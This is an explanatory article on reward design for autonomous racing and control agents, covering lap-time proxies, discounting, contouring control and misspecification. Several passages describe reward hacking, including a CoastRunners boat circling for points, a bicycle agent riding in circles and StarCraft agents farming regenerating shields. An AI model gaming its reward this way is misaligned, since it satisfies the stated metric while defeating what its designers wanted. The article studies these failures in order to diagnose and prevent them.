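# How objectives are specified for autonomous racing and other control agents, and how they go wrong

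## Racing agents, their objectives, and what counts as misspecification

Autonomous racing is the branch of robotics in which a computer program drives a vehicle round a course, against the clock or against opponents. *Expert Knowledge-driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing* (2026) gives the field's primary objective as minimising lap time while complying with race regulations and safety constraints. Regulations and safety are harder to quantify than lap time, but a program that learns or computes how to drive works only from what its designers have specified.

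Researchers race four kinds of vehicle, real or simulated. Gran Turismo, a PlayStation game series, simulates real cars closely enough that the FIA, motorsport's world governing body, has sanctioned one of its titles. One-tenth-scale cars fit on a laboratory floor, and F1TENTH, which *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025) cites, is an open-source test environment for them. Racing drones fly through a series of gates in a fixed order. Full-size driverless cars run on real circuits, and several raced one another in Italy in September 2026 (Euronews, *Driverless race cars compete in Italy in Europe's first autonomous multi-car race*, 2026).

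### The control loop

As a car approaches a corner in Gran Turismo Sport, the program driving it, called the agent, receives an observation of the car's speed, the load on each tyre and the shape of the road ahead. The agent then picks an action, such as half throttle and a little left steering. The game simulates the physics to work out the car's new state, and the cycle repeats.

Wurman, Barrett and colleagues at Sony AI built GT Sophy, an agent that races in Gran Turismo, and described it in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (2022). GT Sophy runs this loop ten times a second. It receives the road ahead as three rows of 60 points, for the left edge, right edge and centreline, covering roughly the next six seconds of travel. It outputs two numbers between −1 and 1, one for steering and one that ranges from full braking to full throttle.

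An agent's policy is the rule that turns an observation into an action. GT Sophy's policy is a neural network. After each step, a reward function scores the result. OpenAI's teaching page *Key Concepts in RL* describes the reward as a number for how good or bad the current state is, and the agent's goal as maximising the cumulative reward, called the return. GT Sophy's reward is a weighted sum. The agent is rewarded for metres gained along the centreline and for gaining ground on an opponent, and penalised for leaving the track, touching a wall, sliding the tyres and hitting other cars.

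The return usually gives later rewards less weight. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number below one, then

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor is as much a part of an agent's objective as the reward is. Stanford's course notes *RL Basics* give a rule of thumb that the agent's effective horizon is about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. GT Sophy's discount factor was 0.9896, which gives 96 steps, or a little under ten seconds of driving. A lap of the Lago Maggiore circuit took it about 114 seconds, so at the start line, a reward at the end of the lap counts for less than a hundred-thousandth of its undiscounted value. Wurman and colleagues therefore trained GT Sophy to gain metres over the next several seconds without incurring penalties, rather than strictly to minimise lap time, and very low lap times followed.

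### Two ways to build the driver

Optimal control is the older approach. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero et al., 2023) describes it as relying on an explicit mathematical model of the vehicle and a solver that searches for the control inputs that minimise a cost function while satisfying the system's constraints. Its usual form in racing is model predictive control, in which the controller uses the model to plan a short distance ahead, executes the first step, and then plans again from where the vehicle actually is. Engineers often compute a fast trajectory beforehand and have the controller follow it. The controller's cost function then measures deviation from that trajectory and does not include lap time.

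Reinforcement learning does not use a planned trajectory. The agent tries actions, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy towards those that led to a higher return. GT Sophy learned to get round a track within a few hours and was faster than 95% of the human players in a reference dataset within a day or two. It then trained for nine days or more, accumulating over 45,000 hours of driving, to cut the last tenths of a second from its lap times.

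Both approaches need a stated objective, called a cost or a reward, and the choice of objective can matter more than the choice of approach. Song and colleagues compared three controllers on a drone-racing track. The first used model predictive control to track a time-optimal trajectory. The second used contouring control, a variant of model predictive control that maximises progress along a reference path while limiting deviation from it. The third was a policy trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for progress through the gates. The table gives each controller's average lap time and share of successful runs.

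| Drone | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulation | no successful run | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Physical drone | no successful run | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

Anyone who judged the simple simulation by lap time alone would have picked the controller that failed most often.

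To find out why reinforcement learning did better than model predictive control, Song and colleagues gave both the same tracking cost. Reinforcement learning followed the trajectory less accurately, so better optimisation did not explain its advantage. They then used the same learning algorithm to train two policies, one to track the trajectory and one to make progress through the gates. In the realistic simulation, the tracking policy failed and the progress policy passed every gate. A time-optimal trajectory uses all the available thrust, leaving none for corrections when the real drone departs from the model. The progress reward did not tie the policy to such a trajectory, and the policy kept a wider margin from the gate edges.

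That result comes from one laboratory's work on drones, but the wider literature is consistent with it. *Race to Recovery* (2026) calls reinforcement learning the strongest demonstrated approach to control at the limit of handling. Researchers are also increasingly combining reinforcement learning with optimal control. *Track-Guided Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Drifting with Minimum-Lap-Time Planning* (2026) solves an optimal control problem for a fast drifting trajectory, then uses the solution as prior data to train a learned controller.

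### One lap, judged three ways

*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a brief for policymakers, distinguishes what a designer wants a system to do, the objective the designer builds into it, and what the system ends up doing. The first two are usually called the intended objective, which includes everything nobody thought to write down, and the stated objective, meaning the reward, cost and constraints given to the agent. Racing teams also judge the result by a measure that need not match either objective. Wurman and colleagues trained GT Sophy on their weighted sum, then assessed it by lap times, race points, collision counts and the opinions of test drivers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends logging the real task metrics separately from the training reward.

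Suppose a full-size car, alone on a circuit, sets the fastest lap of the week. At one corner, two of its wheels cross the white line, which the circuit's rules allow. At the fastest bend, a marshal is standing behind the barrier, and the car passes within a hand's breadth of it at a speed where one damp patch would make the car hit the barrier.

Suppose a real race car is rewarded for progress along the track, with penalties for leaving it or touching a wall. The car could set an excellent lap time without incurring a penalty, yet come close enough to crashing that the engineers who wrote the reward would stop the session. The same engineers might celebrate an identical lap in a video game, where a crash loses only a few seconds and the player can restart. The reward and lap time are the same in both settings, so engineers can't tell whether the reward is adequate by inspecting the formula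 alone.

### Misspecification and reward hacking

An objective is misspecified when it differs from the intended one in a way that changes which behaviour is best. Doubling every term of a reward does not count, because the best lap stays the same. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, uses a slightly stricter definition, in which a proxy (a measurable quantity that an agent optimises in place of the real aim) is misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the true objective's order of preference. By that definition, a reward that ranks two poor laps in the wrong order is misspecified even if it ranks the best lap first.

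Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well on the stated objective but badly on the intended one. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the title term for much the same behaviour. One of their examples is a boat in the game CoastRunners that circled to collect bonuses instead of finishing the race. Misspecification is a fault in the formula for the objective, and it can cause no harm for years. Reward hacking occurs only when an agent is good enough to find the gap between the stated and intended objectives. Krakovna and colleagues warn that a better algorithm may find an intricate unwanted solution that a poorer one would have missed.

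Researchers have tried to make the idea exact. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of reward functions hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that they rank in opposite orders:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Here $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected returns under the proxy and the true reward. Almost every practical reward fails this standard, which limits its use for telling a usable reward from a bad one. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition on how designers choose proxies in practice. A designer has some ordinary behaviour in mind, called the base policy, and picks a proxy that correlates with the true reward across that behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's.

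For a race car, the base policy might be a competent club driver. Club drivers who make faster progress round the lap generally drive better. An agent trained on progress has hacked the reward if it ends up driving worse than the club driver by the team's own standards, but not if it drives somewhat better and falls short of brilliant. The definition also excludes proxies that nobody would choose, such as the true reward with its sign reversed, even though training on one would produce terrible driving.

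### Other faults that look similar

Bad driving has other causes, and they call for different repairs.

A coding fault is a mismatch between the program and what the programmer intended, such as a minus sign missing from the wall penalty or a steering command with left and right swapped. Simulator bugs are harder to classify. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was meant to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They count this as misspecification because the designer had made a false assumption about the simulated physics, which carried over into the task description. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour, classifies such cases differently, separating agents that game a training signal from agents that break the limits their developers thought the environment imposed.

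The most common fault in a racing agent is lack of skill. In its first hour of training, GT Sophy could not get around the track, but two weeks later it could beat champions. The reward stays the same within such a run, so the early failures are not evidence that the reward is misspecified.

A learned goal can also fail in new conditions even when the reward was correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game, with a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it to random places, the agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, with no change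 to the reward.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reserves that term for agents that could still do the intended task in the new setting. One agent in the paper had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When given a partner that took the wrong order, it followed skilfully and accumulated negative reward. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck, which they class as a loss of capability. The racing equivalent might be an agent that has trained only on circuits with painted kerbs at every apex, and that steers precisely towards any paint it finds on a new circuit. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a flawed objective and a badly generalised goal can occur in the same system.

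### A test, and three cases

Most of these faults can be sorted by asking whether a perfect optimiser of the stated objective would do the same thing. If it would, the objective needs changing, because more training will not help. Otherwise, the fault is in the agent's skill or in what it learned from its training conditions. The CoinRun failure is of this second kind, because a perfect optimiser of its reward would fetch the coin wherever it lay.

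The test cannot distinguish a badly chosen formula from a good one with a typing error, because a perfect optimiser would exploit either, so engineers should first check the code against the written formula. The test is also too strict. As Skalse and colleagues note, not every known case of reward hacking is optimal even under the proxy, since an agent may settle into a bad habit that scores well when another would score higher. A milder version covers these cases, and engineers can actually run it. They record the unwanted behaviour and the intended behaviour, score both with the stated objective, and check which scores higher.

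Suppose a car earns a point for each metre of progress along the centreline, and its designers forgot to penalise leaving the track. On every lap, it drives straight across the grass at a chicane. The objective is misspecified because even a perfect optimiser would take this short cut, which yields the same metres in less time.

Now suppose the designers have added penalties for leaving the track and for hitting walls. The car spins into the wall at one fast corner about every tenth lap, and loses far more in penalties than it gains from its speed there. A perfect optimiser would brake earlier, so the crashes come from a lack of skill, and rewriting the reward would address the wrong problem.

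The last car follows a slower one for ten laps and never tries to pass. Suppose a pass earns 30 points and a collision loses 500. Trying to pass then raises the expected score only if the chance of a collision is below 6%. On a wide circuit a perfect driver could surely manage that, so the car's failure to try would be a lack of skill. On a narrow street circuit even a perfect driver might have a one-in-ten chance of colliding. Following would then be optimal, and whether the objective is misspecified would depend on whether the designers wanted a car that gives up the race to avoid that risk. Applying the test here requires knowing how safely the best possible driver could pass, and usually nobody knows that.

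Wurman and colleagues found that an agent rewarded only for progress learned to sit behind a sufficiently fast opponent and collect large rewards without risking a crash. They wanted an agent that wins races, but a reward for distance covered gives the car in second place almost as much as the car in first. They attributed the behaviour to the reward and added a bonus for gaining ground on other cars.

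## Replacing lap time with a signal the agent can learn from

Racing teams want a short lap or a win, but most racing agents learn from a substitute for these goals. GT Sophy, for example, learned to follow a fast opponent from a reward for distance covered. Lap time is easy to define and measure but hard to optimise directly, both for a solver with a model of the car and for an agent that learns by trial and error.

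### The minimum-time problem

Cut the track into short pieces. The time a car spends on each piece is the piece's length divided by the car's rate of advance, so on a track of length $L$ the lap time is

$$T = \int_0^L \frac{ds}{\dot{s}}$$

where $s$ is distance along a reference line such as the centreline, and $\dot{s}$ is the rate at which the car gains it. *Track-Guided Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Drifting with Minimum-Lap-Time Planning* uses an expression for that rate that holds even when the car is sliding:

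$$\dot{s} = \frac{v\cos(\Delta\psi+\beta)}{1-l\kappa}$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $\Delta\psi+\beta$ is the angle between its direction of travel and the line, $l$ is its sideways distance from the line, and $\kappa$ is the line's curvature. The numerator is the part of the speed that points along the track, and the denominator corrects for the inside of a bend being shorter than the outside. A car four metres inside a line of 50-metre radius has $1-l\kappa = 0.92$, so every metre it drives counts as about 1.09 metres of track.

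The minimum-time problem is to find the steering and throttle that make $T$ smallest, subject to the car's dynamics, the grip of its tyres and the edges of the track. Integrating over distance helps a solver because the position of the finish line is known in advance, while the lap time is not. The problem is still slow to solve. For a drone, as Song and colleagues explain, the solver must also compute when to pass each gate, and the full calculation takes hours. It must be done before the flight, using a model that will not quite match the real drone.

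A learning agent needs no such model. It could receive the negative of its lap time as a reward each time it crosses the finish line. Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rejected this option because lap time is a very sparse signal, and changes in it are hard to attribute to particular actions. On a 114-second lap at ten decisions a second, the agent chooses steering and throttle 1,140 times and gets one number back. If the lap is two tenths of a second slower than the previous one, the agent may have braked too early at the third corner, run wide at the ninth, or improved at one and lost more time at the other.

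Early in training the agent cannot finish a lap, so it would learn nothing from lap time. Fuchs and colleagues used training runs of 100 seconds. On one of their circuits even the trained agent needed 126.7 seconds for a lap, so the agent would never have received a lap-time reward there without longer runs.

### Course progress

Their substitute was course progress. After each step, the training program finds the point on the centreline closest to the car and reads off its distance $c_t$ from the start. The reward is the gain since the previous step:

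$$r_t = c_t - c_{t-1}$$

With 80 cars driving for 100 seconds in each round of training, this produces 80,000 rewards, whereas lap time would have produced at most one per car. The resulting agent beat the best human time in each of three car and track combinations, by 0.15, 0.04 and 0.62 seconds. The largest of the human datasets included times from more than 52,000 drivers. Wurman and colleagues later used the same formula as the main term of GT Sophy's reward.

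*Expert Human-Level Driving in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which also uses the formula, points out that it gives more reward for driving on the inside of corners. This agrees with the lap-time objective, because the lap-time integral contains the same correction for the shorter inside path. The agent that Fuchs and colleagues trained still entered corners wide, cut to the inside and ran wide again on the way out, as fast human drivers do, because a larger radius allows more speed.

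A less obvious property of the reward matters more. Over a lap of $N$ steps the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{N} (c_t - c_{t-1}) = c_N - c_0 = L$$

An agent that earns one point per metre of progress collects 5,700 points for a lap of a 5,700-metre track, whether the lap takes 114 seconds or twenty minutes. If training stopped at the finish line and counted early and late rewards equally, the agent would have no reason to hurry. The total is the same at any speed because progress is the change in a quantity that depends only on position, so the intermediate values cancel when the rewards are added. Potential-based shaping, a method for adding bonuses safely, relies on the same cancellation.

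Discounting makes the progress reward favour speed. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, a car that gains $d$ metres per step and keeps driving has a return of $d/(1-\gamma)$, which is proportional to its speed. With GT Sophy's discount factor, the 114-second car gains 5 metres a step and has a return of 481, while a 120-second car gains 4.75 metres a step and has a return of 457. A fixed episode length has a similar effect. GT Sophy's standard training episodes lasted 150 seconds, in which the first car would cover 7,500 metres and the second 7,125. The preference for speed therefore comes entirely from the discount factor and the episode length, which look like technical details of the training.

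### What a ten-second horizon can distort

GT Sophy's horizon of 96 steps, or 9.6 seconds, covers about a twelfth of its lap at Lago Maggiore. Rewards count for gradually less the further away they are, with no cut-off at the horizon. A reward 6.6 seconds away counts for half its value, and one 9.6 seconds away for 37%. Fuchs and colleagues used shorter horizons of 5 to 5.6 seconds.

Discounting works against any manoeuvre that gives up distance now for more distance later, and braking is the main example. Suppose braking early loses 4 metres immediately, but a faster exit from the corner later gains 5. This shortens the lap, but with GT Sophy's discount factor it raises the return only if the car gains the 5 metres within 2.1 seconds. With a discount factor of 0.98, which Fuchs and colleagues used for one of their cars, the limit is 1.1 seconds.

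Fuchs and colleagues found that their first agents ground along the walls instead of braking for sharp curves. They attributed this to the short-term bias and added a penalty for touching a wall. *Expert Human-Level Driving in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* keeps such a penalty but justifies it differently, describing wall contact as a strategy that saves time. If scraping the wall is quicker in the game, an agent that minimised true lap time would do it too. A longer horizon would not fix this, because the objective would still lack a rule that human drivers take for granted.

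A ten-second horizon seems to be long enough for a single corner. Emily Jones, one of the drivers who raced against GT Sophy's lap times, reported that she braked later than the agent into the first turn, but the agent left the corner faster and reached the next one first. Wurman and colleagues found the same pattern in many corners when they compared Igor Fraga's laps of the Sarthe circuit with the agent's. GT Sophy had therefore learned to give up distance entering a corner in order to leave it faster, which an agent with too short a horizon might not learn.

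A ten-second horizon may be too short for longer plans. GT Sophy took the first chance to pass on a straight, sometimes leaving its opponent enough room to pass it back. It also fought to overtake cars that were about to serve a time penalty, when it could have waited for them to slow down. Wurman and colleagues list these as strategic weaknesses and don't attribute them to the discount factor, but a horizon that short would discourage waiting.

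Raising the discount factor makes it harder to attribute rewards to individual actions. At 0.999 the horizon would be 100 seconds, and the estimated value of turning the wheel slightly would depend on about a thousand later decisions, most of them unrelated to it. Fuchs and colleagues describe a trade-off between a biased reward that is easy to attribute to actions and one that is closer to lap time.

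### Charging for time instead

A designer could also penalize the agent by a fixed amount at every step until it finishes. Without discounting, the total penalty is proportional to the lap time, so in principle this is a more faithful objective than progress.

Wurman and colleagues tested a fixed penalty per step at Lago Maggiore. Their standard reward produced an average lap of 114.47 seconds over five training runs. With the fixed penalty, the average was apparently more than 130 seconds.

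In this comparison, the reward that was closest to lap time in principle produced much slower laps, and arithmetic suggests one reason. With a penalty of one point per step and GT Sophy's discount factor, a 114-second lap and a 120-second lap both have a return of about −96 at the start line, and they differ by only 0.0003. For most of the lap, then, nothing the agent does changes its return by an amount it could detect. A longer horizon might have narrowed the gap in lap times, but with the drawback that Fuchs and colleagues describe.

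### Following a better line

Progress has to be measured along some line, and a designer can choose a faster one than the centreline. Evans, Engelbrecht and Jordaan (2021), in *Reward Signal Design for Autonomous Racing*, tested this with simulated one-tenth-scale cars. A conventional controller followed a precomputed path of minimum curvature, which is usually close to the fastest path, and a neural network adjusted the steering to avoid obstacles. Every agent earned 1 for completing a lap and −1 for crashing. Evans and colleagues then added one of three kinds of reward:

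- A position-based reward paid for progress along a line.
- A velocity-based reward paid for speed in the direction of the line, minus a charge for distance from it.
- An action-based reward charged for steering, on the theory that a car on the path of least curvature steers least.

They tried the first two with both the centreline and the minimum-curvature line. Lap times are in seconds, and the results with obstacles come from 1,000 laps per agent.

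| Added reward | Clear track | With obstacles | Laps completed with obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 | 11.1 | 99.8% |
| Position, centreline | 8.5 | 10.0 | 95.8% |
| Position, minimum curvature | 9.6 | 9.9 | 98.3% |
| Velocity, centreline | 9.5 | 9.4 | 99.9% |
| Velocity, minimum curvature | 8.5 | 8.8 | 94.3% |
| Steering charge | 9.8 | 10.2 | 97.0% |

The faster reference line made the velocity-based agent faster, but with obstacles on the track, its failures rose from about 1 to 57 laps per 1,000. It made the position-based agent more than a second slower on a clear track. These results come from one small circuit, so the exact ranking may not hold on other tracks, but they show that a faster reference line does not guarantee a faster car. The plain path follower, which has no neural network, lapped the clear track in 7.2 seconds. All the learned agents tended to keep away from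 the track edges, which made their turns tighter and slower.

The steering penalty is a proxy that failed. A path of low curvature needs little steering over the whole lap, but a driver must first steer towards the outside of the corner to get onto it. Because the agent avoided steering at each moment, it stayed in the middle of the track and took a long path through the corners.

*Dynamic Lookahead Distance via Reinforcement Learning-Based Pure Pursuit for Autonomous Racing* (Elgouhary and El-Wakeel, 2026) relies even more on a precomputed racing line. The controller steers towards a point further along the line, and the learned policy only chooses how far ahead that point should be. The reward combines speed, progress and smoothness with a penalty for the curvature of the line near the car. The policy cannot change that curvature, so the term effectively penalises each moment spent in or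 near a bend. In simulation, the policy set the best lap times of the tested controllers on two tracks it had not trained on, 33.16 seconds at Montreal and 46.05 seconds at Yas Marina.

*Track-Guided Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Drifting with Minimum-Lap-Time Planning* brings lap time itself back into the reward. Its simulated car earns points at every step for matching the position, heading, slide angle and speed of a precomputed minimum-time trajectory. Taken alone, such a reward has an awkward side effect, because a slower lap contains more steps and so more chances to earn points. The reward therefore ends with a bonus that depends on the lap time $t$ and the planned optimum $T^*$:

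$$R_{\text{end}} = k\,e^{-0.2\,(t-T^*)}$$

A lap four seconds over the optimum earns 45% of the maximum. The coefficient of 0.2 has to change with the track. At Willow Springs, the agent's best lap was 26 seconds slower than the plan and would have earned about 0.5% of the maximum with the same coefficient, too little to distinguish a decent lap from a bad one. Over 20 test laps, agents trained with the bonus had more consistent lap times than agents trained without it. Their best laps on three circuits were still 12% to 17% slower than the plan, probably in part because the planner and the simulator used different models of the car.

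### Contouring control

Predictive controllers face the same problem in another form. They have to replan many times a second, which leaves no time to solve for a whole lap. Liniger, Domahidi and Morari (2017), in *Optimization-Based Autonomous Racing of 1:43 Scale RC Cars*, replaced minimum time with progress over a short planning horizon. In simplified form, their contouring controller minimises

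$$J = \sum_{k=1}^{N} q\,e_k^2 \;-\; \rho\,\theta_N$$

where $e_k$ is the car's predicted distance from a reference path at step $k$, $\theta_N$ is its progress along the path by the end of the horizon, and $q$ and $\rho$ are weights. The track edges and the car's physical limits enter separately, as constraints.

The ratio of the two weights determines how the car drives. A large $q$ keeps it close to the path, and a small one lets it choose its own route between the track edges. Liniger and colleagues used the centreline as the path but set $q$ low, so the line served mainly to measure progress. Their palm-sized cars then drove much like expert drivers, at more than 3 metres per second. The horizon was short even for cars of that size, at up to 40 steps at 50 steps a second, or 0.8 seconds.

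Finding the closest point on the path to the car is itself an optimisation problem, and too slow to repeat inside the main one. Liniger and colleagues therefore made progress a separate variable for the solver to optimise, and penalised any gap between that variable and the car's true position along the path. They set the penalty high because, with a low one, the solver could have improved its score by increasing the progress variable while the car lagged behind.

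The weights need tuning, and the right values depend on the car and the track. According to *Contextual Tuning of Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Racing* (2021), a truly time-optimal formulation might need less tuning, but it is much harder to solve in real time.

### Is it the objective or the optimiser?

Song and colleagues credited the reliability of their learned drone policy to its progress objective rather than to better optimisation. The three objectives they compared differ in how much each one fixes in advance.

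Trajectory tracking fixes both the path and the timing. If the drone falls behind, the target point moves on without it, and the controller may cut a corner or attempt an impossible manoeuvre to catch up. Contouring control fixes a path but leaves the timing free. The learned policy's reward fixes neither:

$$r_k = \lVert g - p_{k-1}\rVert - \lVert g - p_k\rVert - 0.01\,\lVert\omega_k\rVert$$

Here $g$ is the centre of the next gate, $p_k$ is the drone's position and $\omega_k$ is its rate of rotation. The reward also adds 10 points for finishing and subtracts 10 for a collision. Song and colleagues examined each trained policy's expected return from different positions in front of a gate. The tracking policy's expected return was highest near its reference point. The progress policy's was low near the edges of the gate because it had learned that drones there tend to crash, even though its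 reward has no term for a safety margin.

Song and colleagues tested the tracking objective with both methods but the progress objective only with reinforcement learning, because standard optimal control cannot handle a function of that shape. The results therefore don't show how a predictive controller would have done with the better objective. In practice, the effects of the method and the objective are hard to separate, since the choice of method determines which objectives an engineer can use.

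Engineers can also make the older controllers reliable by giving up speed. In earlier work on the same track, a drone followed a time-optimal trajectory planned with less than full thrust and finished every run at 6.12 seconds a lap. An expert-tuned contouring controller averaged 5.8 seconds, and the learned policy averaged 5.35.

In *Drive Fast, Learn Faster*, Hildisch, Ghignone and colleagues (2025) note that reinforcement learning controllers on physical race cars had consistently been slower than the best conventional ones, which they attribute to the difference between simulation and reality. They avoided this difference by training a one-tenth-scale car on a real track. The policy adds corrections to a conventional controller's commands. It is rewarded for progress along a reference line and penalised for leaving the track or triggering a safety filter.

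One battery charge, or 20 to 33 minutes of driving, was enough to train the combined system. On a 41-metre track, its best lap was 9.26 seconds, compared with 10.41 for the conventional controller. A version without the conventional controller needed 82 minutes of training to reach 9.65 seconds. The short lap helps because, at ten decisions a second, it takes only about 93 decisions, so a discount factor like GT Sophy's would cover all of it.

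The learned system was faster, but it crossed the track boundary twice over three training runs on this track, while the conventional controller completed its 20 test laps without crossing it. On a second track, the learned system crossed the boundary six times. Lap times do not show these crossings. Most were slightly clipped corners, which is roughly what one would expect from a reward that favors the shorter path.

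Hildisch and colleagues also tried to make failures easier to learn from. Whenever a run ended badly, the training program lowered the stored rewards for the preceding steps, most of all for the last ones. In simulation, this made no statistically relevant difference to average lap time, but it made training runs more alike.

### Rewarding the win

All these rewards are based on some measure of speed, but the aim of a race is to finish first. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio, 2025) removes progress from the reward and trains two drones against each other. A drone earns 10 points for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing one while behind, and 50 for completing a lap first, with small penalties for crashes and abrupt rotation. The reward isn't only for winning, but on a six-gate lap a drone that leads throughout earns 110 points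 and one that follows throughout earns 30, so staying in second place is much less rewarding than it was under GT Sophy's progress reward.

Progress rewards still worked better for a drone training alone on a clear course. On a figure-of-eight track, a drone trained on them lapped in 4.76 seconds, against 5.29 for one trained on gate rewards. Pasumarti and colleagues then placed obstacles so that the drone had to move away from the next gate before reaching it. The drones trained on progress rewards failed all 50 runs on both tracks. The drone that trained alone, on gate rewards, completed 98% of its runs on the figure-of-eight and none on the more complex track.

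In simulation, the policy trained against an opponent won 91% of its races on average across tracks and opponents. Against the progress-trained drone, it won 50 out of 50 on the obstacle-free figure-of-eight and 42 out of 50 on the obstacle-free complex track. It also coped with the obstacles. The solo and competitive versions of the gate reward differed only in the number of drones, so the improvement came from competition.

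The drone probably fails at obstacles because it stops trying detours before it discovers that it can recover the reward they lose. The progress reward penalises it for every centimetre it moves away from the gate, so each early attempt at a detour brings an immediate loss. Pasumarti and colleagues blame this reward for the failures and say that it constrains exploration. A perfect optimiser of the reward would surely fly round the obstacle, however. The drone gets back whatever it loses on a detour when it approaches the gate again, by the same cancellation that makes slow and fast laps equal, and it can then earn more reward at the gates beyond.

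They also tested a progress reward with an added overtaking term, much like GT Sophy's, and it often did worse than progress alone. Since GT Sophy beat champions with a similar combination, the poor result may be due more to the weights on the two terms or the choice of tracks than to rewarding overtaking.

The evidence from real flights is limited to three races per pairing. Average speed differed from simulation by 0.43 metres per second for the competitive policy and 0.76 for the progress-trained one, so the competitive policy transferred better, but the two tied on overall win rate. The competitive policy drew all three races against the policy with the overtaking term, which flew poorly and lost to every other policy. In two of those races, the competitive policy's drone crashed while clearly ahead. Its training had not included opponents that flew so erratically.

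The competitive drone also slowed down after its opponent crashed. Its average speed on the complex track fell from 5.9 to 5.3 metres per second and its top speed from 9.9 to 8.7. With its lead secure, the drone could lose points only by crashing, and only discounting still gave it a reason to fly fast. The objective therefore suits a team that wants to win races but is misspecified for one that wants lap records.

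## Bonuses for partial success and the loops they can create

Some reward functions give an agent points for partial success, such as each metre of progress or each gate it passes. Researchers call these extra points shaping rewards. They make learning easier, but an agent that can collect them repeatedly may score higher by never finishing the task. The best-known case comes from a boat-racing game.

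### The boat in the lagoon

Most people who play CoastRunners try to finish the course quickly, ideally ahead of the other boats. The game gives them points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for getting further round it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained with that score as its reward. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing, and had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing.

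The agent found an isolated lagoon and turned in a wide circle there, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. It still scored about 20% higher on average than human players, and higher than a boat could by completing the course normally.

Dharna and colleagues point out that the agent's circling resulted from the layout of the course as well as the reward. If the targets had been in slightly different places, or there had been no lagoon, the agent would probably not have learned to circle. Giving points for items along a path is a reasonable way to keep a player on the path, as long as the items don't reappear after they are collected.

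### When circling overtakes finishing

Whether a boat scores more by circling or by finishing depends heavily on the layout, as some invented figures show. Suppose a boat at the mouth of a lagoon can finish the course in 60 seconds, hitting ten 20-point targets on the way. Finishing earns another 1,000 points and ends the run, for a total of 1,200. The lagoon holds three more 20-point targets, which reappear six seconds after each hit. A circle through all three takes six seconds, so circling earns ten points a second. After 120 seconds it has earned the same 1,200 points, and the 21st circle takes it past that total.

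The designers could change when the targets reappear without changing the reward formula. If the targets took a minute to reappear, an agent would have to circle for 20 minutes to catch up. If they never reappeared, it could collect the lagoon's 60 points only once.

Raising the finishing bonus, the obvious fix, makes the boat finish but gives it no reason to finish soon. With a bonus of 10,000 points, the boat would have to circle for 17 minutes to earn as many points as it gets for finishing. But it can do both, so with five minutes left, its best plan is to circle for four minutes and finish in the last one.

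Discounting gives the boat a reason to hurry, but it also shrinks the finishing bonus. Suppose rewards lose 10% of their value with each second of delay, which gives a horizon of ten seconds, close to GT Sophy's. The original bonus of 1,000 points, a minute away, is then worth 1.8 points. Continuing the race is worth about 24 points in total, and circling indefinitely is worth about 68. The bonus would have to exceed 25,000 points for leaving the lagoon to be worth more than circling in it.

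### Paying for half of a cycle

The same fault appeared before CoastRunners, in 1998, when Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). Dharna and colleagues describe a similar case in the battle game StarCraft II, where agents earned rewards for damaging enemy shields that grow back. The agents let the shields recover and damaged them again instead of destroying the enemy.

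In all these cases, the agent earns a reward for a change that it can undo, or that undoes itself, without penalty, so it can earn the reward again.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small version of CoastRunners for studying the problem. A boat moves one cell at a time around a ring of eight cells, four of which hold arrows pointing clockwise. The agent earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow cell in the arrow's direction and loses 1 point for every step. A separate score, hidden from the agent, measures clockwise movement minus anticlockwise movement.

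A lap takes eight steps and earns 12 − 8 = 4 points. Stepping on and off a single arrow takes two steps and earns 3 − 2 = 1. Both behaviours earn half a point per step. The board printed in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) has an arrow on every second cell, so they also earn their points at the same moments and are worth the same under any discount factor. Both learning algorithms that Leike and colleagues tested still learned to step back and forth, probably because a two-cell loop is easier to find by chance than an eight-cell one.

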